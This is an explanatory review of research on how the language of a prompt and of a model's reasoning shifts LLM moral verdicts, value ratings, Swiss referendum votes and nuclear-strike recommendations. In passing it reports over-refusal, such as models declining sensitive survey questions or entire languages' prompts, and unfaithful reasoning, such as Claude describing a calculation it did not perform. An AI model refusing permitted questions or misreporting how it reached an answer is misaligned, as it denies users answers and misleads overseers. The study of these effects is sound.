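Dilemmas and quarrels mix many considerations, so a changed verdict doesn't show which topics are sensitive to language. In a small, informal test in March 2026, a tester asked four recent models about named topics instead. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored each topic from 0 to 100 on how important and how positive it is for society, 20 times in each of four languages.

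Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. The shifts went in broadly the same direction in all the models. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both gave homosexuality relatively high scores when prompted in Chinese.

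The two larger models varied more with language than the smaller ones. On average, a topic's score had a standard deviation across languages of 6.9 points in Opus 4.6 and 6.0 in GPT-5.4, compared with 4.2 in each of the smaller models, though a gap of that size could be chance. Sonnet 4.6's low figure is weak evidence that its views are stable, because it gave nearly every topic 60 to 70 points, which left little room for variation between languages, and it refused to answer in Hindi in all 20 samples.

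These numbers are best treated as a rough guide. Four languages are too few to tell whether Arabic is unusual. Repeating a prompt 20 times reduces random variation, but any peculiarity in the translation affects all 20 answers. The biggest weakness is the scale itself, which combines importance with approval. Someone who thinks abortion is a very important issue but deplores it has no clear number to give. If the Arabic wording stressed "positive" a little more than the English did, scores for controversial topics could fall without any change in the model's stance. Scores for religion rose while those for sexual topics fell, which makes a general shift in the use of the scale less likely but can't rule out a wording effect of this kind.

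*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) examined some of the same issues on a much larger scale. It put 864 questions from the WVS and the Arab Opinion Index, a survey of Arab countries, to 26 models, including GPT-5. The questions concerned 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and the models received them in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. Twenty-nine of the questions dealt with subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

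Chat models refused 24 per cent of these sensitive questions, compared with 12 per cent of harmless ones. Refusals were most common on LGBTQ+ topics, at 42 per cent, while the models readily answered questions about gender equality. GPT-5, however, refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones.

The language of the prompt also affected how often models refused to answer, but the direction of the effect depended on how the question was put. Models told to imagine being a citizen of the country refused less often in the local language than in English. An apparent shift in a model's stance on homosexuality may therefore come partly from a change in its refusals. Zahraei and colleagues also compared the models' answers with national surveys and found that answers in the local language were generally no closer to local opinion.

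### Votes on real laws

Translation may have affected all these results. A Swiss experiment avoids most of this problem, although it deals with policy rather than moral dilemmas. Switzerland holds national referendums several times a year, and the government publishes a booklet about each one in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the official summaries of 48 votes held between 2021 and 2026 and had them vote yes or no in all four languages.

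Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the German prompts and dropped out of the main comparison. These are the results for the other eight, in per cent:

| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3 | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 |
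| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Command A | 77.1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |

Llama voted yes on 54 per cent of the proposals in French and 94 per cent in Italian, though it read official versions of the same text. Mistral voted yes on 17 per cent in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. However, it refused 42 per cent of the Romansh prompts. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower the Romansh figure to about 48 per cent, still far above the German one. Very little text exists in Romansh, but scarcity of text can't explain Llama's results, because Italian isn't short of it.

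For the other six models, the changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out. DeepSeek's share of yes votes ranged only from 54 to 60 per cent, yet on almost a fifth of the proposals its vote depended on the language. Barmettler found no correlation between the shifts and how French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss people actually vote.

High consistency can also have uninteresting causes. Grok's votes agreed across languages largely because it voted no on nearly everything. GPT-5.4's German votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, so it may have remembered the outcomes, which would lead it to vote the same way in any language. Barmettler tested several models on referendums held after their release and found no significant drop in how often they matched the result. But the samples were small (eight referendums each for Llama and Command A), so memory could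 still account for part of GPT-5.4's near-perfect consistency.

### Which questions move most

One of these studies counts changed votes, another averages scores, and a third reports a fall in condemnations, so comparing their figures is a poor way to rank kinds of question by how much language affects the answers. Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they suggest that language matters most where a model's answer was already unsettled.

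Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, wrote 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, answered fairly consistently across translations. Even within English, though, consistency varied by topic. On a scale of inconsistency where 0.46 is a complete reversal, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on related questions about euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. A model whose view of euthanasia depends on whether the question is about morality or law is likely to be sensitive to translation too, so some of what looks like an effect of language on such topics may be ordinary instability.

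In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, to rate how acceptable various acts were on a scale of 1 to 5. The study used nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. It compared acts involving institutions, such as paying an official informally to get a permit, evading tax or reporting an employer's wrongdoing, with private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

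In the first of two experiments, with 24 scenarios and 48,128 ratings, language accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation. That figure understates the effect because it leaves out shifts that go up in one scenario and down in another. For a typical scenario, the average ratings in the nine languages had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. This is still small, and ratings varied as much on private matters as on institutional ones. It need not conflict with the larger changes in verdicts on Reddit quarrels, since a shift of 0.2 points is enough to turn a yes into a no in a close case.

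The second experiment compared scenarios that explicitly described an institutional failure, such as an official being corrupt, with versions that left it ambiguous. Ratings varied more between languages in the ambiguous scenarios than in the private ones, and the difference was large and unlikely to be chance. Powdthavee suggests that naming the wrongdoing triggers the same trained response in every language, while an ambiguous case lets associations that differ between languages affect the rating. This is plausible, but the main test planned in advance, which compared ambiguous and explicit versions of the same scenarios, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

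The effect of language also differed widely among the ambiguous scenarios, whose standard deviations across languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points. The models were clearly stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali about scenarios in which officials exploit citizens or organisations betray their members. Verdicts varied least in two scenarios about nepotism, even though customs on favouring relatives differ a great deal around the world. A model's answers therefore do not always vary with the language on questions where societies disagree.

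Verdicts on clear cases can also change with the language. Li, Kang and De Bie left contested quarrels out of their Reddit set, but DeepSeek and Qwen were still milder in Chinese. Perhaps those cases were clearer to the forum than to the models, whose majority verdict excused 36 per cent of the people the forum had blamed even in English. The choice of model can matter more than any of this. With the same Swiss booklets, the language affected one of GPT-5.4's 48 votes and 24 of Mistral's.

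## Reading a dilemma in one language and reasoning about it in another

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may reason in the language of the prompt. If it then judges a quarrel more mildly in Chinese than in English, the cause could be either the Chinese story or the Chinese reasoning. Comparing an all-English condition with an all-Chinese one can't show which. Li and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate the two.

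### The two-by-two design

They had models judge each dilemma under four conditions: an English or a Chinese story, each with English or Chinese reasoning. Write Y(s, r) for the percentage of narrators a model condemns when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r, with E for English and C for Chinese. The *reasoning effect* is the average change in Y when only the reasoning language changes, and the *input effect* is the average change when only the story's language does:

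reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )

input effect = ½ ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )

Suppose a model condemns these percentages of narrators (the figures are invented):

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 40 | 32 |
| Chinese story | 38 | 31 |

Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the condemnation rate by 8 points for English stories and 7 for Chinese ones, so the average reasoning effect is 7.5 points. Switching the story to Chinese lowers the rate by 2 points when the reasoning is in English and 1 when it is in Chinese, so the average input effect is 1.5 points. An ordinary comparison, which changes both languages together, would have found only the overall drop from 40% to 31%. The formulas for both effects ignore the direction of a change, so they measure how far condemnation rates move but not whether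 they rise or fall.

### Results for nine models

The study used the 847 Reddit dilemmas and the 1,048 Chinese ones, which Li and colleagues adapted from multiple-choice questions into first-person stories. To set the reasoning language, they gave each model a standing instruction such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Nine of the 13 models completed all four conditions. Of the other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't write out separate reasoning.

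On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 points and the input effect 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3.

Nearly all the models were also more lenient than people, even when they both read and reasoned in English. On average they condemned 39.6 per cent of the Reddit narrators, compared with 53.6 per cent for the forum, and 29.7 per cent of the narrators in the Chinese set, compared with 50 per cent in the original human labels. Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, was the only model harsher than people, and only on the Reddit stories. Reddit commenters choose to judge strangers, though, so they may be harsher than most people.

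The condemnation rates that Li and colleagues list for each model don't reproduce their headline figures. Put through the formulas above, the Reddit rates give 11.3 and 7.2 points instead of 7.2 and 3.5. For Grok 4, they imply a net change larger than the share of verdicts that flipped, which is impossible, so some of the listed rates must be wrong. A repeat of the Reddit experiment with Google Translate gives figures that do add up. These are the effects in percentage points for the eight models in it:

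| Model | Input effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GLM 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 7.8 |

On average, the reasoning language again has about twice the effect of the language the dilemma is read in, but this difference comes from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. The two effects are similar in the other five models, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular model.

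### Equally many flips, but in one direction

The reasoning language and the story's language change about equally many verdicts, though the averages could suggest that the reasoning language changes twice as many. On the Reddit set, changing only the reasoning language flipped 17.8 per cent of verdicts, averaged over the nine models, and changing only the story's language flipped 18.3 per cent. On the Chinese set, changing the story's language flipped more (16.1 per cent, against 13.1 for the reasoning language).

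The averages differ because when reasoning in Chinese changes a verdict, it usually makes it more lenient. Li and colleagues examined 13,017 pairs of verdicts on the Reddit set that differed only in reasoning language. The verdict flipped in 19.3 per cent of pairs, and 67.9 per cent of those flips went from condemning in English to excusing in Chinese. The rest went the other way, so the condemnation rate was 6.9 percentage points lower with Chinese reasoning. Changing the story's language made some models harsher and others milder, and the study found no overall direction.

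When the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning both changed, the flip rate ranged from 16.2 per cent for GLM to 36.5 per cent for Ernie, using whichever of the two sets of dilemmas produced more flips for each model. Much of this may be ordinary instability. Li and colleagues did not measure how many verdicts flip when a story is reworded within one language, and in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, retelling dilemmas in English changed about as many. Changing both languages also flipped only about 21 per cent of the Reddit verdicts on average, hardly more than changing either one alone, which suggests that the same borderline cases flipped each time. But two thirds of the flips went in the same direction, which instability alone wouldn't explain.

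### Severity and priorities

A model could become milder in two ways. It could weigh the same considerations as before but need more to condemn somebody, or it could weigh different considerations, for instance by caring more about loyalty to family. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues had five language models score each story from −2 to +2 on the six foundations of the MFQ-2, according to how far the narrator followed or went against each one. They split authority into family and institutional authority, because the Reddit quarrels are mostly about relatives and the Chinese dilemmas mostly about workplaces and civic rules. For each model and condition, they then fitted the equation

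log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₇x₇

where p is the probability that the model condemns the narrator and the x's are the seven scores. The constant β₀ represents severity, the model's readiness to condemn when every score is zero. The other coefficients represent its priorities.

Ernie shows the pattern most clearly. On English Reddit stories, switching its reasoning from English to Chinese lowered β₀ from 0.22 to −0.73, which reduces the chance of condemnation from 55 to 33 per cent for a story that scores zero on every factor. Its coefficient for care barely changed, from −0.76 to −0.75. Across the models, the seven coefficients ranked similarly in both conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). Li and colleagues conclude that models keep the same priorities when they reason in Chinese but apply them more leniently.

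Yet their paper also concludes that reasoning language "activates genuinely different moral frameworks on identical facts". It bases this on three case studies. In one, a couple have taken in the wife's sister and her husband, who lost their apartment to medical debts. The couple ask their guests to stop showering together. In the all-English condition, the model condemned the couple for imposing a pointless restriction on guests under great stress. In the all-Chinese condition, it defended the couple's right to set rules in their own home and added that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

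These cases are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning language. Li and colleagues chose them because the verdict had flipped and the foundation scores had shifted a lot. The languages of the story and the reasoning also changed together, so the Chinese story could be responsible. But the correlation of 0.88 is also less decisive than it seems. It compares rankings of only seven coefficients, so three swaps between neighbours would lower a perfect correlation to 0.89. The foundation scores also predict verdicts only moderately well, at about 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A consideration they don't capture, such as a custom about bathing, could therefore appear or disappear without affecting the correlation.

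One change in priorities was also consistent across all nine models. Between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions on the Reddit set, the coefficient for purity fell, so the models became more forgiving of narrators who appealed to purity. This shift came mainly from the story's language, but it may not be real, because the scoring models agreed less on purity than on any other foundation.

On average, the language seems to change how severely models judge more than which considerations they weigh, though in particular cases it probably changes both. *One Model, Many Morals* supports this, since it found that verdicts varied across languages much more than the reasoning did, with utilitarian arguments dominant in five of the six languages.

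### A nuclear decision in English and Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used the same design with Japanese and a very different question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a fictional country in the last round of a strategy game. The country was far ahead and had nuclear weapons, and its opponent could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. These are the percentages of runs in which the model chose to launch, with 30 runs per condition:

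| | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93 | 37 |
| Japanese prompt | 80 | 7 |

By the formulas above, the reasoning effect is 64.5 points and the input effect is 21.5 points. Reasoning in Japanese did not lead to more launches, so the leniency that Li and colleagues found in Chinese does not hold for every language other than English.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. Without any instruction about reasoning language, the model launched in 40 per cent of the English runs. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent. The effect of language also depends on the model. In a wider test without that instruction, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models launched in most runs in every language.

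In that wider test, Claude Sonnet's explanations used moral terms such as "civilians" or "disproportionate" in 80 per cent of the Japanese runs of this scenario and 43 per cent of the English ones. In English, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs with such terms and 11 of the 17 without them. This looks more like a change in what the model considers than a change in severity. However, the model had to give its chosen action before its explanation, so it may have used the moral terms to justify a choice it had already made.

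Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations from Japan's experience of nuclear war. This is possible, but French prompts also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches in this scenario to zero, and the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 explanations.

### Other explanations for the reasoning effect

A bad translation can't explain the reasoning effect, because the story is the same when only the reasoning language changes. The instruction is a more serious problem, because Li and colleagues asked for Chinese reasoning and also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker. It may have imitated the opinions it associates with one. To test this, they told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50 to 37 per cent for Ernie, from 29 to 25 per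 cent for Qwen and from 12 to 8 per cent for Claude. With only 30 stories, the changes for Qwen and Claude seem to amount to one story each, so the test can hardly distinguish imitation from other explanations. Touchent's experiment is better evidence against imitation, since its instruction required Japanese reasoning without assigning a nationality.

Models also didn't always reason in the language they were told to use. They almost always switched to Chinese for English stories when told to, but some kept reasoning in Chinese about Chinese stories when told to use English. DeepSeek complied 74 per cent of the time and Grok 73 per cent. Among the six models that complied more than 90 per cent of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2.

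Ernie never reasoned in English about the Chinese versions of the Chinese dilemmas, even when told to. Yet it is listed as condemning 43.6 per cent of narrators when told to reason in English and 31.5 per cent when told to reason in Chinese. If those rates are right, the 12-point gap came from the instruction itself or from the language of the final explanation. Ernie has by far the largest reasoning effect, so this considerably weakens the main result.

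Another possibility is that models deliberate less in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. But Chinese often needs less than a third as many characters to express the same content, so the real difference in length may be small. Shorter reasoning also isn't necessarily worse. In an example from *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model trained to reason in Japanese wrote much less on a biology question than a comparison model, and both answered correctly. Comparing only verdicts whose reasoning had the same amount of content would help to settle this, but Li and colleagues leave that for later work.

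In the quarter of pairs whose English and Chinese reasoning was most similar in content, 14.5 per cent of verdicts flipped, compared with 19.3 per cent overall. The rate fell to 2.9 per cent where the final explanations were also very similar, but that is almost inevitable, because an explanation of why somebody was wrong will rarely resemble an explanation of why they were right. Differences in the reasoning therefore seem to account for some of the flips, though perhaps not most.

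Written reasoning may also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude saying it had calculated a cosine when the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the model. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), some of the 13 models tested gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much cruder moral reasoning.

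Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took the reasoning a model had written for a maths problem in one language and inserted it after the same problem in another. With reasoning from Telugu, an Indian language with relatively little text on the web, accuracy on Chinese problems fell to 40 per cent. With reasoning from Chinese, accuracy on Telugu problems rose to 87 per cent. The written reasoning affected the answers, but so did the language of the question. With the same Swahili reasoning, accuracy was 33 per cent on English problems and 26 per cent on Swahili ones.

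Models may also rely more on their reasoning in some languages than in others. When Zhao and colleagues put a wrong number into the last step of the reasoning, one model repeated it in 12 per cent of English cases and 59 per cent of Chinese ones. If the same pattern holds for moral verdicts, Chinese reasoning could affect them more than English reasoning simply because the model follows it more closely. Swapping the reasoning between English and Chinese versions of a moral dilemma would separate the effect of its content from the effect of the instruction that produced it.

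### Which language models compute in

A model may write its reasoning in one language and use another internally. Models process text in a series of layers, and a technique called the *logit lens* converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied it to four open models. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent of the next word appeared in the intermediate layers for 41 per cent of words in Aya 23, the most multilingual of the four, and 71 per cent in Gemma 2. This happened mostly with nouns and verbs, which carry most of the meaning.

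Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal numbers to push their sentences towards a topic, such as animals. Adjustments derived from English text generally worked better than those derived from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like numbers influence what the model writes.

Whether this amounts to thinking in English depends partly on how it is measured. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a method that matches each internal state to the language whose typical pattern of internal numbers it most resembles. The second method found much less English in the same states. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and there is no independent way to tell which method is right.

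Other work suggests that models use concepts shared between languages. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness in all three. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared processing even in models trained without a dominant language. It also reports that altering a few features in the final layers can change the output language.

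A model built in China doesn't necessarily compute in Chinese. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen, the internal states for languages with plenty of text were close to those for English. However, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models trained mainly on Japanese default to Japanese.

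Shared concepts could explain why priorities remain similar across languages and why Chinese stories have no consistent effect, since a story and its translation would lead to much the same internal state. The language of reasoning could still matter, because each word a model writes influences the next, and Chinese words may bring up different associations. *x1* (2026) provides some evidence of this for facts. It found that models recall knowledge about a culture more accurately when they reason in a language associated with it, and that larger models still show this advantage. But the studies of internal language used simple words, facts and problems with correct answers, so they can't explain why reasoning in Chinese would make a model more lenient rather than more severe.

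## Whether a language brings in the values of its speakers, and whether it should

To find out whether a model has picked up the views of a language's speakers, researchers have to compare its answers in that language with the speakers' own answers. A change in the model's answers from one language to another isn't enough to show this.

### Agreement with native speakers

*One Model, Many Morals* made this comparison in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It used four collections of moral questions. Two originated in English and one in Chinese. The fourth, UniMoral, has separate human answers for each of the six languages, so one can compare a model's Hindi answers with those of Hindi speakers.

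For each of 194 UniMoral dilemmas, the models chose between two actions. These are the F1 scores, first averaged over all 13 models and then for four of them:

| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
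| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The study concludes that models do best in English even when the standard is what each language's own speakers chose. The scores of individual models suggest that failures to give a usable answer may explain this result. People chose the two actions about equally often, so a model that guessed at random would score about 0.5, and one that always picked the same option would score about 0.33. Gemma scored 0.13, far below both. It may have consistently chosen the opposite of what people chose, but more likely it often failed to give a usable answer. The prompts required a strict computer-readable format, and in one published example the software could find no verdict in the Hindi reply.

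Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less in Hindi. The other two, both from the Llama family, did about as well in Hindi as in English. The average gap between English and Hindi therefore probably reflects models' ability to do the task in Hindi more than whose values they have learned.

The Russian scores support the same conclusion. On UniMoral, the models' verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed in only 9 to 13 per cent of cases, yet the average score was 0.75 in English and 0.57 in Russian. If the verdicts hardly changed, most of that gap must come from unusable answers or from differences between the English-speaking and Russian-speaking people who set the standard.

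Translation could also play a part. Only the answers are native to each language, although *One Model, Many Morals* describes the dilemmas as native too. Kumar and Jurgens (2025) explain in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* that they built UniMoral by having a language model write variations on classic psychological dilemmas in English, adding English dilemmas from Reddit, and machine-translating everything into the other five languages. People checked the translations, but a Hindi speaker was still judging a situation first written in English.

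### What accuracy means when people disagree

In UniMoral, three people recruited online judged each dilemma in each language, and the "correct" action is the one that at least two of them chose. When the vote was two to one, a model marked wrong still agreed with one of the three.

Small panels also limit how well any model can score. Let q be the share of all speakers who prefer the more popular action. The probability that a panel of three will choose it is

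P = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If 90 per cent of a language's speakers prefer an answer, the panel will choose it 97 per cent of the time, but if only 60 per cent do, this falls to 65 per cent. A model that always gave the majority view would be marked wrong on about a third of these closely divided questions. The more the speakers of a language disagree, the lower the best possible score, so a model could score worse in Russian than in English just because the Russian speakers agreed less.

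Individual people are harder still to predict. Kumar and Jurgens gave three small models an annotator's MFQ-2 scores, cultural values, self-description or earlier choices, and asked which action that person had chosen. On average, the models did no better than chance. More capable models might do better, but the result is a reason not to treat somebody's language as a good guide to their verdicts.

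The Chinese-made questions are the most direct test of whether Chinese prompts bring in Chinese norms, because answers are scored against the judgements of Chinese annotators. The 13 models did no better on these questions in Chinese, averaging 0.46, than in Russian (0.51) or English (0.52). But all three scores are close to what guessing between two answers would give, so the models hardly followed the annotators' judgements in any language.

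### Shared arguments and little copying

*One Model, Many Morals* also examined whether the arguments for the verdicts changed with the language. Llama 3.3 70B rated how much each explanation from one model, Qwen3.5 27B, relied on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall well-being, received the most weight in every language except Hindi, with 38 to 56 per cent of the total. In Hindi, duty-based ethics received the most, with 38 per cent.

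The researchers see this as a Western way of reasoning that the model applies across languages. That is doubtful because some prompts named the theory to use. One group of questions told the model to reason as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and others told it to apply duties or virtues. The results depend on how many questions of each kind there were, and perhaps on which ones produced a readable answer in Hindi.

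The researchers also tested whether models were repeating moral arguments from their training text. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public, and a tool that searches that text for word-for-word matches. About 3 per cent of the wording of the English responses matched, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Correct and incorrect answers matched equally often. The researchers limited how many matching passages the tool kept per response, which may have lowered the figure. OLMo is also mainly an English model, so other models might behave differently.

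Most matching pages were in the same language as the response (89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish). But the most frequent matches for Chinese responses included essay-writing services and a site about the video-game industry. These pages probably shared stock phrases with the model's answers and had no influence on its morals. The search makes it unlikely that the model was reciting stored judgements, but it can't identify the text from which a model learned to judge differently in Chinese and English.

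### Comparisons with national surveys

Surveys allow a comparison with far more than three people per question. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used 13 questions about whether certain acts are justifiable, which the World Values Survey and the European Values Study word identically. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each question ten times in each language that interviewers had used. If interviewers in a country had used several languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews.

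The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but its answers in languages from the same family were not clearly similar. Its answers came closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. They showed smaller differences between Western and non-Western countries than the surveys did.

The model condemned cheating, such as dodging taxes or taking bribes, in nearly every language, and more harshly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers on it were spread out and often landed near the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the model interpreted the phrase "political violence" differently from one language to another.

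Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves on the group of questions that includes homosexuality and abortion. In one passage they call the model more restrictive than people outside the West. But they also report that Western respondents are more accepting of these acts and that the model's answers cluster around Western levels, which would make it more permissive than people in most other countries. The rest of their results fit better with the model being more permissive.

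Some of the lost variety comes from the method. Interviewers in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia used only Arabic, so the model gives identical answers for all seven countries. Argentina, Mexico, Peru and nine other Latin American populations share one set of Spanish answers. No model could match all of these countries in such a test. However, this doesn't explain why the model's answers on divorce are close to Western opinion rather than, say, halfway between Morocco's and Lebanon's.

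Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used the MFQ-2 instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two small open models completed it 100 times in each of eight languages, using the official translations. For six of the languages, Aksoy compared the results with those of 100 people from Atari and colleagues' data. The models' scores were closest to people's in English and furthest in Arabic and Japanese.

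All four models gave higher scores to loyalty and purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian, taken together, than in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Persian. That is roughly the opposite of the pattern Atari and colleagues found in people, so the languages don't seem to have brought in their speakers' values.

The grouping is crude, since many Spanish speakers live in Latin America and Russia is not a rich Western democracy. Three of the models also rated nearly all six foundations higher in the European languages, perhaps only because they used the scale differently. Unlike Haslett and colleagues, Aksoy did not standardise the scores.

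### English and Chinese styles of thought

Lu, Song and Zhang report the best-known evidence that a language brings in its speakers' culture in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie 3.5, 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The tests concerned two differences that psychologists have reported between Americans and East Asians: whether people put themselves or their group first, and whether they explain events by looking at separate objects and formal logic or at the whole context.

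*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes several of the tasks. In one, the model chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with, for example, their family. In Chinese, both models chose pairs that overlapped more. In another, the model had to accept or reject the argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the models were more likely to accept it in English. In Chinese, they also judged it more likely that two kindergarteners who fight would one day be lovers.

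These shifts match the differences between Americans and East Asians, and Lu and colleagues describe them as medium to large. They also affected GPT's advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT preferred an insurance slogan about "your future" in English and one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

Later studies only partly support this. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight newer models. Each main experiment had 30 to 60 questions, while most of the original tasks had 4 to 12. They found no overall effect of language in any experiment, though a few models were sensitive to it in particular tasks. Sun and Wang wrote their own questions because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs.

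One of their tests asked whether people's behaviour came from their character or their situation. It was unlikely to find the effect, because the prompts in both languages told the models to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction makes answers in English resemble those in Chinese. GPT, Ernie and Qwen still responded differently in the two languages.

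Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, with separate models for drawing pictures. On 18 measures of thinking style and emotion, the effect of language matched the human pattern in eight cases, contradicted it in seven, and was not significant in three. The task about character and situation was one of the eight matches. The original finding therefore seems real for some tasks in GPT and Ernie, but it isn't a general switch from an American to a Chinese outlook.

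### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lu and colleagues asked whether answers move in the expected direction when the language changes, while Vicario and colleagues asked how close the answers in each language are to those of its speakers. A model's answers can move in the expected direction and still be far from those of the speakers. Suppose that, on average, English speakers rate the justifiability of divorce at 7 out of 10 and speakers of another language rate it at 3. If a model answers 7 in English and 6 in the other language, its answer has moved in the expected direction but is still three points from that of the other language's speakers, while its English answer matches that of English speakers exactly.

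The subject matter differs too. Overlapping circles and syllogisms about cigarettes are not moral questions, and a model could learn from Chinese text to emphasise context without learning what Chinese people think about euthanasia. Models also have plenty of English and Chinese text to learn from, whereas the worst results in *One Model, Many Morals* and Aksoy's study were for languages that include Hindi and Arabic. But the difference in tasks can't explain why Sun and Wang's results differ from those of Lu and colleagues, because they tested much the same thing. The choice of models and questions must matter there, which is a reason not to expect the effect in a model that nobody has tested.

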